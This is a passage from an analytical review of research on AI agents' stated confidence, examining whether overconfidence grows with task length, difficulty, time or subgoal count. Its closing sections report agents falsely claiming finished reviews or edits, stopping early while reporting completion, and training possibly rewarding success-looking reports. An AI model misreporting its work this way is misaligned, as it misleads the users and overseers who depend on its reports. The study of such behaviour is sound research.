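Li and colleagues tracked the working agent's own confidence across a much larger set of runs. They used five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching, its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each agent could search the web and open pages, with at most 80 tool calls. Each model attempted every question eight times.

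The agents' mean confidence fell from 77% halfway through a run to 65% at the end, while their success rate was 31%. The gap between confidence and success therefore shrank from 46 percentage points to 34, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.46 to 0.34. ECE nearly equalled the gap both times, which means the agents were overconfident at almost every level of stated confidence.

Li and colleagues do not specify which runs the 31% covers. That figure is below the average success rate on each set of questions (32% to 50%) and for each model (38% to 62%). It may cover only runs of at least eleven steps, since they used only those runs to analyze AUROC during the run. Short runs succeed more often in similar work, so leaving them out would lower the success rate and probably widen the gap at both points.

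The wording of the question is a more serious problem. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues asked agents at each tool call how likely the step was to produce useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. An agent could reasonably rate a search 80% likely to be useful and still think it would probably never find the answer. This mismatch may account for at least part of the 46-point gap halfway through the run. In other versions of the prompt, tested with one of the models, they asked for the chance that the current path would lead to the correct final answer. AUROC followed the same pattern over the run, but they report no average confidence for these versions.

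The evidence on ranking is stronger than the evidence on the gap. Halfway through the run, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged no more than 0.60 over the 15 combinations of model and question set. It was still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then rose to 0.85 at the end. Final confidence was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run when the run succeeded and 6 points below when it failed. Confidence in successful and failed runs moved apart in all 15 combinations.

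These last figures are hard to reconcile with a 12-point fall in mean confidence. If 31% of runs succeed, a rise of 15 points in those runs and a fall of 6 in the rest would leave the mean almost unchanged. Both results could be right if confidence at the halfway point was well above its average for the first 70% of the run, or if the calculations covered different runs. Until the discrepancy is explained, the late gap in confidence between successful and failed runs is better evidence of self-correction than the fall in the mean.

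The late improvement is large enough to be useful. Suppose a user treats any confidence below 80% as a warning of failure. Halfway through, 68% of these warnings were correct, which is only slightly higher than the 62% of all runs that failed. At the end, 95% were correct, but they still caught only 46% of the failures. The other failed runs ended with a stated confidence of 80% or higher.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize, and then combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these four searches. The combined search led it to the right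 man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. The low scores were reasonable given how poor the searches were, but they were little help in predicting whether the agent would eventually find the answer.

To count switches, Li and colleagues searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. These counts are probably too low, because the method found only about three quarters of the switches that human annotators found in a sample. Before an agent's last switch, its confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome (below 0.15 for every model and question set). Five steps after that switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. For one model, Li and colleagues also examined easy, medium and hard questions separately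 and found the same pattern in each group.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A researcher can identify the last switch only once the run is over, and the steps after it are also the closest to the end. Confidence may become more accurate at that stage because the agent has nearly finished, which is one of the confounders Hathidara warns about. The prompts also contribute to the effect, because an agent asked about its current step or path is not trying to predict what will happen if it later changes course.

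The open outcome only partly explains why the early forecasts were weak, because the runs already contained some evidence of failure that the working agent's confidence did not reflect. In a smaller test, a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's warnings.

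Early confidence was more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out from a command line. The three models Li and colleagues tested on it had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. They also switched paths less often, in 50% of runs and about twice per run. Li and colleagues suggest that early mistakes matter more in such work. A command can change files that the agent needs later, whereas an abandoned web search leaves no lasting changes, so the state of the work after ten steps is a better guide to how it will end.

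This can't be the whole explanation, because software repairs also change files. Halfway through the repairs that Kaddour and colleagues studied, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.64, no better overall than in the web searches. Li and colleagues don't report a confidence gap for Terminal-Bench, so it isn't known whether the better ranking came with less overconfidence.

### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is between the studies of software repair. Barkan and colleagues found that confidence rose during the work in the Claude Sonnet models they tested, while Kaddour and colleagues found that it fell sharply in a Claude Opus model. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

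The studies also differ in who makes the forecast. Barkan and colleagues had agents judge their own work in the conversation where they did it, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate assessor. This can matter even when the model is the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to rate a repair as more correct when it appears as their own earlier output than when a user presents it in a new conversation. A working agent might therefore grow more confident as its own work accumulates, though Khullar and colleagues tested only single repairs, not long runs.

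A tendency to favor work by the same model explains less. In a test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. But Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both models were overconfident about both sets.

The studies also measure progress differently, which can make the same forecasts appear to move in opposite directions. Suppose confidence in every run starts at 70%, falls steadily to 50% three quarters of the way through, then rises to 90% by the end. Half the runs last 10 steps and half last 40. Average confidence is 63% a quarter of the way through, 57% at the halfway point and 50% at three quarters, which looks like growing doubt. Barkan and colleagues instead averaged forecasts by step number, holding finished runs at their last estimate. With that method, the average dips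 in the first few steps, climbs to 77% at step 10, falls to 70% at step 30 and rises to 90% at step 40.

The three checkpoints that Kaddour and colleagues used all come before the last quarter of the run, when an agent usually completes its solution and may see its own checks pass. In Barkan and colleagues' step-by-step averages, finished runs carry more weight at later steps. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the finished repairs of GPT and Claude received about the same average confidence as the tasks had before the run, while the Sonnet models ended their runs more confident than they began.

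Barkan and colleagues' method also hides what happens in the longest runs. They keep finished runs in the average, which prevents the set of runs from changing, but by step 60 much of the average may come from estimates that agents made long before. Leaving out finished runs would not help, because the remaining runs would increasingly be those in which agents were struggling.

The prompts may also matter. Kaddour and colleagues asked their assessor to look for confusion, which probably encouraged doubt. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that its 70 tool calls were more than it strictly needed, which may have made it more confident that it had time to recover. No model appears in more than one of the three studies, and the tasks differ too, since SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified are different collections of repairs. With so many differences at once, the results don't show which matters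 most.

None of the three studies sorts tasks by required length, so they can't show whether agents correct themselves more on long tasks than on short ones. If the gap between confidence and success rate starts 30 points wider on long tasks, confidence has to fall 30 points further during those runs to remove the difference. A drop that large is possible, since Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 41 points between the first and last checkpoints. But its confidence fell in nearly every run, whether or not the run succeeded, and most of the gap returned when a reviewer saw the finished repair.

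## The view that difficulty, not length, explains the pattern

Long tasks are usually hard. If an agent's overconfidence depends only on how often it fails, the gap between its confidence and its success rate will be wider on long tasks, even though their length doesn't cause the difference.

### The base-rate argument

Suppose an agent states a 75% chance of success on every task. It is 15 points overconfident on tasks where it succeeds 60% of the time and 45 points overconfident on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time, whether the tasks take 10 steps or 100.

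Now suppose 100 short tasks consist of 80 of the easier kind and 20 of the harder kind, and 100 long tasks have the opposite mix. The table shows the agent's overconfidence in percentage points.

| | Easier tasks (60% succeed) | Harder tasks (30% succeed) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 15 | 45 | 21 |
| Long | 15 | 45 | 39 |

Overconfidence is 18 points higher on the long tasks than on the short ones overall, but it doesn't grow with length among tasks of equal difficulty.

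At least one real agent began its tasks with the same forecast each time. Hathidara studied an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, doing household chores in the text-based simulation ALFWorld. When he ran it on 64 tasks without random sampling, its forecast at the first step was always a 50% chance of success. In his main evaluation, it succeeded in 20% of its attempts.

The argument also holds for less rigid forecasts, as long as confidence falls by less than the success rate does. Difficulty alone can cause this. The LifeEval questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* are all roughly the same length, yet models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest.

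Length and difficulty are related, but not closely. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Every agent tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, with the strength of the correlation ranging from 0.13 to 0.57.

Some of the hardest repairs were short. Twelve of the repairs that no agent completed needed at most ten changed lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four of them would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour. One was for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. On high-resolution screens, the library doubled a figure's resolution and then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded the figure. The fix took three lines in the code that saves figures.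 The best agent spent 61 steps and edited four files of display code instead.

The agents' repairs for these twelve tasks ran and passed the agents' own tests, but failed the official ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção did not collect the agents' stated confidence, but an agent whose own tests pass has little reason to doubt its work. If it stated 75% confidence in these repairs, it would be 75 points overconfident on tasks that a person could finish within an hour.

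### Failing runs often last longer

Sorting runs by their actual length creates a separate problem because failure can itself make a run long. The agent in the company chat, for example, reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The longer runs can therefore contain more of the failures.

Sorting runs by length can create a trend even when every task is equally long and equally hard. Suppose an agent attempts 100 such tasks, states 60% confidence each time and succeeds on 50. Of the successful runs, 40 end within 30 steps, but only 20 of the failed runs do. The shorter runs then succeed 67% of the time (40 of 60), so the agent looks 7 points underconfident on them. The longer runs succeed 25% of the time (10 of 40), so it looks 35 points overconfident on those, a difference of 42 points.

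Failed runs are longer than successful ones in most comparisons. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that the failed runs of three coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer for all 19 of their agents, by 14% to 112%.

But these comparisons mix tasks of different difficulty, and the result reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task. Across the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, probably because the better agents read more code before editing and spent more of their steps on testing. Each agent attempted each task only once, so this comparison is between different agents and doesn't show whether one agent's failures last longer than its successes on the same task.

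When Hathidara had his agent attempt the same ALFWorld tasks repeatedly, its failed attempts lasted longer than its successful ones. About 75% of the time, a random step from a successful attempt comes earlier in its run than a random step from a failed attempt at the same task. The coding agents may differ because they can submit a wrong repair at any time, while an ALFWorld agent that hasn't finished its task usually has to keep going until it runs out of steps.

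Success doesn't always decline steadily with run length either. According to *Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on agents that operate a computer, very short runs tended to fail because the agent answered too early. Success peaked at a small number of steps and then declined as runs grew longer. An agent that always forecast the same chance of success would therefore look most overconfident on the shortest and longest runs.

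Averaging over steps instead of runs introduces the same bias, because a run of 30 steps counts ten times as much as a run of three. In Hathidara's data, the untrained agent's mean confidence was 48% both over the first three steps of its attempts and over all steps. But successful attempts supplied 20% of the early steps and only 6% of all steps, because failed attempts were, by a rough calculation, about four times as long. The gap between confidence and success was therefore 28 points in the early steps and 42 points overall.

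Qwen2.5-14B, a larger version of the model, averaged 65% confidence in the early steps and 53% overall, but the gap still rose from 36 points to 42. Counting each attempt once at each checkpoint would avoid this bias.

### What confidence responds to

The base-rate argument assumes that an agent's confidence doesn't respond enough to difficulty. Hathidara designed a protocol to find out what confidence does respond to. It calculates AUROC in four ways that differ only in which steps they compare. AUROC is the chance that a step from a successful attempt has higher confidence than a step from a failed one.

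Pooled AUROC compares any step of any successful attempt with any step of any failed attempt, so it can be high simply because the agent recognizes easy tasks. Suppose an agent always states 80% confidence on one task, where it succeeds in three attempts out of four, and 40% on another, where it succeeds in one out of four. If all the attempts are equally long, its pooled AUROC is 0.75, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones within either task.

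Between-task AUROC isolates this ability by replacing each confidence value with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count. The agent in the example again scores 0.75.

Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages the results over tasks. This holds difficulty fixed, and the example agent's AUROC drops to 0.5, which is chance. The average excludes tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because they have no success-failure pairs to compare.

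An agent can still do well on the within-task measure without being able to tell which attempts will succeed. Suppose its confidence falls from 80% to 70%, 60% and 50% over the first four steps of every attempt, however the work is going. A successful attempt ends after two steps and a failed one after four. Only the failed attempt includes the two lowest values, so the within-task AUROC is 0.75. Depth-matched AUROC removes this advantage by comparing attempts at the same task only at the same step number. Here it is 0.5, because the two attempts have identical confidence at steps one and two, and the successful attempt has no steps three and four to compare.

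As a check, Hathidara calculated AUROC with the agent's confidence replaced by a score that falls with each step. This depth-only baseline contains no information about the agent's work. The table shows the results for the untrained 7B agent over all steps in ALFWorld.

| AUROC | What it holds fixed | Agent's confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Nothing | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Between-task | Differences between attempts at a task | 0.88 | Not reported |
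| Within-task | Task difficulty | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Depth-matched | Task difficulty and step number | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The agent was much better at telling easy tasks from hard ones than at telling good attempts from bad ones. This was also true in the first three steps, where the step number had no predictive value. In those steps, between-task AUROC was 0.83, while within-task AUROC was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.70, based on only 20 tasks). At the first step, within-task AUROC was close to chance. The depth-matched result over all steps (interval 0.57 to 0.72) suggests that the agent could judge how an attempt was going, but only weakly.

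Even after training, the model's confidence doesn't consistently predict outcomes better than step number and output length. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, Hathidara trained the model to predict the outcome, and its confidence then reached pooled AUROCs of 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in the text adventures of TextWorld and 0.85 in the simulated shop WebShop. The predictor based only on step number and output length did better in ALFWorld (0.79) and TextWorld (0.86), but worse in WebShop (0.80). The recordings included only one attempt per task, so he couldn't calculate the within-task measures. When he removed the part of trained confidence that step number and output length could predict, the remainder still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81.

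*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports more encouraging results on agents' ability to judge individual attempts. It compares successful and failed attempts of equal difficulty across nine sets of tasks and four models. Stated confidence distinguished successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.74, and 0.78 on the agent tasks. So confidence can reflect more than difficulty, though how much more evidently depends on the model and on when researchers ask.

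These AUROC figures measure ranking, not the overconfidence gap. The 7B agent ranked tasks well but was still 28 points overconfident in its early steps. Hathidara's results therefore show that difficulty and step number can make confidence look more informative than it is, but not that difficulty explains why overconfidence might be larger on long tasks.

### Making tasks longer on purpose

One way to separate length from difficulty is to start with tasks that agents can do and make them longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues did this with HORIZON, a set of more than 700 tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. They collected over 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

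They lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip. Each extension of an operating-system task, for instance, typically adds one or two permission checks. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one. In a web example, the agent has to find what customers say about a brush, then the cost of the latest cancelled order, then the cost of the latest pending order. The required length of the combined task is the sum of the required lengths of its parts, plus any actions needed to coordinate them.

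Success rates generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. In the robotics tasks, the GPT agent's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% on the longest, and Claude's fell from 96% to 4%. Success on web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, while success on operating-system and database tasks lasted longer.

Some of the decline may come from how the researchers chose the original tasks. For web browsing and operating systems, they kept tasks on which GPT-5-mini had perfect success in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the success rate would have fallen somewhat on a second try even if the tasks had stayed the same. This can't explain a fall to 7% in robotics, where the measured success rate was already below 100% on the shortest tasks.

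The combined risk of the separate parts can't explain it either. Even ten independent tasks, each with a 93% chance of success, would all succeed about 48% of the time. Joining tasks evidently made them harder in a new way. In one failed run, the robot tried to grasp a second cube without putting down the first, a mistake that is impossible in a task with only one cube.

HORIZON therefore provides good evidence that lengthening a task lowers success, but no direct evidence about overconfidence, because Wang, Bai and colleagues did not record stated confidence. They recorded whether each run succeeded and sorted the failures into seven types, such as planning errors and forgotten instructions.

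### Difficulty as the way length acts

HORIZON also suggests a reply to the view that difficulty explains the pattern. If making a task longer makes it harder, then difficulty is how length increases overconfidence. A longer task gives the agent more chances to fail, so its success rate falls, but its confidence doesn't fall enough to match. Controlling for difficulty would therefore hide this effect of length.

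Difficulty is a rival explanation only when it comes from something other than length. In a collection of software repairs, for example, the longer tasks might come from unfamiliar codebases that agents would find hard even in a short task. Researchers should control for that kind of difficulty. But if they compare only tasks with equal success rates, they also remove the difficulty that length creates. If they then find no link between length and overconfidence, they can conclude only that length has no effect apart from lowering success. *InteractiveWorld* has the opposite problem, since its longer tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

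Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's forecast may not need to know whether difficulty or length causes the overconfidence. If forecasts are usually 40 points too high on long tasks and 10 points too high on short ones, the user should discount forecasts on long tasks more. Length is a useful warning sign because people can often estimate it in advance, while they can't observe the agent's true chance of success.

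Whether length or difficulty causes the overconfidence affects how to fix it. Suppose an agent states 75% confidence on each of two tasks and succeeds 30% of the time on both. The first consists of 60 easy steps, each with a 98% chance of success. The second contains a single obscure bug that the agent usually misunderstands. Dividing the first task into six parts of ten steps, and checking each part before starting the next, gives each part an 82% chance of success. If the agent still states 75% for each part, it is slightly underconfident. Dividing the second task doesn't help, because the agent still succeeds only 30% of the time on the part containing the bug.

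### Short and long tasks with equal success rates

Researchers could test whether length affects overconfidence other than by lowering the success rate by comparing short and long tasks that the same agent completes equally often. They might choose short tasks with one hard part and long tasks made up of easy parts, so that the agent succeeds on about half of each. They would then ask the agent how confident it is, using the same wording at the same points in each run.

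Because the two groups have the same success rate, any difference between their overconfidence gaps must come from stated confidence. If the gap depends only on the success rate, it should be the same for both groups. If the agent overlooks how small risks add up, it will state higher confidence on the long tasks and be more overconfident about them. Or it might treat length as a sign of difficulty and become too cautious. This comparison also avoids the dispute about percentage points and log-odds, because the group with the higher average confidence relative to its success will be the same on both scales.

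Agents may find it harder to notice the failures that occur in long tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that some kinds of failure occur mainly in long tasks, including forgetting an instruction given near the start. In one of their examples, an agent shopping for new items later adds a refurbished one to the cart. An agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to lower its confidence after breaking it. But the agents that misunderstood the short Matplotlib bug probably didn't know they had failed either. Experiments would need to test which kind of failure agents notice more easily.

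Matching long and short tasks by an agent's past success rate can create a false difference in overconfidence. Suppose an agent usually fails on long tasks and usually succeeds on short ones, and researchers pick tasks of each kind on which it succeeded in half of its past attempts. The long tasks will include some on which the agent was lucky, and the short tasks some on which it was unlucky. On new attempts, it might succeed on 45% of the long tasks and 55% of the short ones. If it gave the same forecast for both, it would look 10 points more overconfident on the long tasks only because of how the tasks were selected. To avoid this, researchers need to choose the tasks using one set of runs and check the success rates on another.

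The studies of agents' confidence by Barkan, Kaddour, Li and their colleagues did not make this comparison. Office-document tasks might be a good place to start making it, because agents' scores on them barely changed with estimated human time in the study by Khanal and colleagues. However, the longer document tasks may need only a few more tool calls, so they would test the effect of human time more than that of the number of steps.

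## Whether overconfidence grows with elapsed time or the number of subgoals

Researchers can measure a task's length by its number of steps, by time, or by its number of subgoals, such as forty receipts to enter into an expense report. Most of the evidence on time concerns whether agents succeed or how well they judge durations, not how confident they are. For tasks with many subgoals, there is also evidence that agents report success when parts of the work are missing.

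### Clock time and human time

Elapsed time is a poor measure of a task's length because it also depends on the model and the software around it. In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a blog post from August 2026, agents had to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, while GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Their programs passed similar shares of the tests, 65.1% and 60.5% respectively.

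Failure affects clock time as well as the number of steps. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that failed command-line runs took 1.4 times as long as successful ones, averaged over eight models. But the direction depended on the agent framework. GPT-5.5's failed runs took longer than its successful ones in one framework (3.6 minutes against 2.5) and slightly less time in Codex (1.3 against 1.6). The same forecasts could therefore look most overconfident on long runs in the first framework and on short runs in Codex.

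Human time avoids this problem. METR times software engineers on its tasks and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human time of tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that limit. The horizon measures only success, so it can't show whether confidence also falls as human time rises.

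### Can agents judge how long a task takes?

An agent can allow for a task's length before a run only if it can estimate that length. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* provides some evidence on whether agents can do this, although it asked for estimates in minutes instead of probabilities.

In the program-rebuilding experiment, each agent had to predict its running time in its first line of output. Claude's predictions averaged 99 minutes and GPT's 72, and they varied little between programs. The post reports that the slope of predicted against actual time, on logarithmic scales, was 0.24 for Claude and 0.19 for GPT. With a slope of 1, a program that takes ten times as long would get a prediction ten times as long. With Claude's slope, the prediction would be only about 1.7 times as long. Chance delays that no forecaster could foresee may partly explain the low slopes.

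Claude looked much better calibrated than GPT because its usual guess happened to be close to its average running time. On runs shorter than 25 minutes, it overestimated the time by about as much as GPT did on the same tasks. Claude's good average is therefore weak evidence that it can tell short runs from long ones.

A second experiment used 235 tasks from 18 existing tests of AI systems, with newer models and no time limits. Claude Fable 5 predicted about three times the actual duration and GPT-5.6 Sol about seven times. The errors were largest on short tasks, while some predictions for tasks of several hours were about right. Failed runs don't explain the overestimates, which were no smaller among the 260 runs that scored at least 95%.

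The post also tested whether agents could tell how long they had worked once they had finished. It copied each completed session and asked for the elapsed time under five conditions:

- With a tool that gave the elapsed time, agents were almost always right.
- With only their ordinary tools, they were off by a few percentage points.
- With all tools disabled, they did slightly worse.
- When the model received a reconstructed transcript outside its usual software, its estimates became much worse.
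- When the reconstructed transcript had no timestamps or other mentions of time, the error doubled.

Agents could still rank the runs by duration without these clues. They may have relied partly on transcript length, which had a correlation of 0.91 with actual running time. But estimates made within the original session still had a correlation of 0.4 with running time after controlling for transcript length, so the agents were also using other information.

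None of these results measures overconfidence about success. An agent can expect a job to take an hour, finish it in ten minutes and still have been right about its chance of succeeding. The doubled error is in the agents' memory of finished runs, not in their forecasts. Three of the four models also rated their finished programs too highly, but those ratings estimated the share of tests passed, not the probability of success.

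The flat predictions are more relevant. If an agent uses expected duration as a sign of difficulty and expects nearly every task to take an hour and a half, it would be too cautious on short tasks and not cautious enough on long ones, so its overconfidence would grow with task length. The post doesn't test whether agents reason this way.

A time limit ties success more closely to elapsed time, because the agent must finish before the limit. Timeouts caused most of the failures in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks. An agent that loses track of time might forecast a high chance of success on work it has no time to complete. However, the tendency to overestimate durations would lower its forecasts.

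### Human time or the number of commands?

*TerminalWorld* compares human time with the number of commands a task needs. Chu and colleagues built 1,530 tasks from recordings developers had made of their own command-line work. They checked 200 by hand and ran eight models on those. For each task, they had the length of the original recording and a reference solution containing only the necessary commands.

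The number of commands a task needed predicted failure better than the time a person took. Success rates were between 25.0% and 41.2% on tasks with at least 21 commands, however long the person took, and reached 70.6% on tasks with 6 to 10 commands. Agents succeeded on 25.0% of tasks that needed at least 21 commands but took the person less than a minute, and on 51.0% of tasks that needed at most five commands but took more than three minutes. Chu and colleagues explain that a person's time includes time spent waiting for the computer, such as while it compiles a program, and waiting isn't difficult for an agent.

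Chu and colleagues did not ask the agents for forecasts. If an agent had stated a 75% chance of success on each of these tasks, it would have been overconfident by 50 points on the tasks that were quick for humans but took many commands, and by 24 points on the slow tasks that took few. The same forecasts could therefore show overconfidence growing with the number of commands but shrinking with the time humans need.

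These results are weaker evidence about human time as METR measures it. The recordings lasted seconds or minutes, and most were demonstrations that the developer had already planned. METR's engineers work out the solution while being timed, so their times include the thinking that a planned demonstration leaves out.

The number of commands is also an imperfect measure of length. In at least one time group, tasks with 6 to 10 commands had a higher success rate than slow tasks with 1 to 5. Longer solutions may also require more specialized tools, so some of the effect of length may come from agents not thinking to use them. In 55.3% of failed runs, the agent never tried a specialized tool that the reference solution used. One agent spent 56 turns building a DjVu document by hand, although programs for creating such files were already installed.

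### Judging the whole task by a typical part

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of achieving each subgoal in a task, independently of the others, and it forecasts 90% for the whole task by considering a typical subgoal. If the task has one subgoal, the forecast is correct. With five subgoals, the chance of achieving them all is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the forecast is 31 points too high. With ten, the chance is about 35%, and the same forecast is 55 points too high.

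The error also depends on whether the subgoals tend to fail together. If all five always succeed or fail together, the whole task succeeds 90% of the time and the forecast is correct. If no run fails on more than one subgoal, half of the runs contain a failure, and the forecast is 40 points too high.

The whole task fails if any subgoal is still unmet at the end, whereas an agent can often repair a failed step.

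*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' success on both whole tasks and their parts. Its 100 tasks involve repeating the same computer work for each item in a set, such as entering receipts into an expense form or students' marks into a spreadsheet. The paper groups the tasks by the number of steps people needed. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 using a computer directly, the best of the eight agents tested. The last two columns show how overconfident this agent would be if it correctly judged its chance of completing a typical item and gave that as its chance of completing the whole task.

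| Steps people needed | Items completed | Whole tasks completed | Gap in points | Overstatement of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 54.9% | 16.2% | 39 | 6 times |
| 100 to 200 | 47.9% | 6.8% | 41 | 13 times |

On this assumption, the gap in percentage points hardly grows because success on whole tasks is already low, but the overstatement of the odds doubles. Wu and colleagues did not record the agent's confidence, so the table shows only how large the error could be.

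The agent's failures probably clustered in certain tasks rather than occurring independently across items. Across all the tasks, it completed 51.4% of items and 11.5% of whole tasks. If each task had five independent items, it would have completed only 3.6% of whole tasks, and fewer still if it also had to do the closing work that many tasks require, such as emailing a finished form. However, the number of items varies, and some tasks may have had fewer than five.

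An error on one item can also make later items fail. When Wu and colleagues gave each item to a separate agent built on GPT-5, the share of items completed fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one run, an agent deleted receipts that earlier agents had uploaded, searched the wrong folder for them and gave up. The next agent had no information about this mistake, so it uploaded a receipt and reported its own part as complete. An estimate of each item's chance of success would have been too high here, even if it was accurate on the assumption that the earlier work was sound.

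### Stopping before every part is done

Wu and colleagues found that agents often fail by stopping early. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 had to enter details from five supporting files. It entered details from two, moved on to emailing the form, and never sent the email. They suggest that an agent can mistake success on one item for success on the whole task, for example when the screen shows "Invoice submitted successfully" after the first of several invoices. They do not report how often agents stopped early.

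*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a test that varies the number of items while keeping each one fairly easy. In one part, the agent must find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items in a code repository that fit a description. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks with 50 items, but only three of nine with 100. Since each item was easy, the difficulty seems to have come largely from persisting and keeping count. But more items also require more steps, so the test doesn't separate the effect of subgoals from that of steps.

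Early stopping explains only some of these failures. Cai and colleagues also ran three GPT models in simpler agent software, with and without a rule that kept them from finishing before they had enough valid items. Their results add up to 43 of 216 runs completed without the rule and 55 of 216 with it. Most runs with the rule still failed, often because the agent kept submitting items it had already found.

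Early stopping can also hide the effect of length. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, such as grading homework submitted by email. They sorted the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns across all models. Success rates were generally lower in groups with more turns, but the middle and longest groups did not clearly differ, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents may have stopped some tasks before exploring enough of the available information.

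If so, sorting tasks by their average number of turns would weaken any trend. A task that needs forty turns, but that most models give up on after fifteen, would be grouped with shorter tasks and lower that group's success rate. The flat result is therefore weak evidence that required length doesn't matter.

### "Task complete" as a forecast

An agent that reports a task as complete is implicitly predicting that its work will pass a check. If such reports were false more often on tasks with many subgoals, that would suggest that overconfidence grows with the number of subgoals.

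The largest set of such reports comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a collection, for example to find security problems in a billing service. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, it falsely claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the unread files.

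Agents' claims of a complete review seemed to depend little on how much work remained. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made this claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. A sensible forecast would be much lower for the agents that had read less.

Smyth and colleagues made their file collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. This hints that false claims are more common on bigger tasks, but the researchers weren't testing for that. Their five scenarios differ in the kind of work as well as the number of files, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of size. The main results of *PushBench* give success rates and repeated submissions, but not the share of false claims at each number of items.

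Other studies show how agents can mistake part of a task for the whole. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3% of the false statements it classified in agents' reports overstate how far the task succeeded. The most common kind claims that unfinished work is complete. In one case, an agent told to replace text boxes with a dropdown menu changed one form, checked that the program still built and reported that all changes were in place, but controls elsewhere on the page still used text boxes. In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent filling in the host cities of 21 conferences claimed to be finished after eight.

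Even a count of false claims at each task size could be misleading. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each subgoal and reports success in 80% of its failed runs, regardless of task size. On tasks with one subgoal, it fails in 10% of runs and falsely claims success in 8%. On tasks with five independent subgoals, it fails in 41% of runs and falsely claims success in 33%. False claims are about four times as common on the five-subgoal tasks, but the agent is equally likely to admit a failure on both. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting false claims as a share of failed runs, as Smyth and colleagues do for incomplete runs.

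A completion claim is also much less informative than a stated probability. An agent may write "task complete" whether it is 55% or 99% sure, so the claim doesn't show how overconfident the agent is. The claim may not express a belief at all. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, which would encourage an agent to claim completion regardless of the evidence. This could produce more false claims on long tasks without changing the probability the agent would state if asked, because longer tasks take more effort to complete but claiming completion still takes little.

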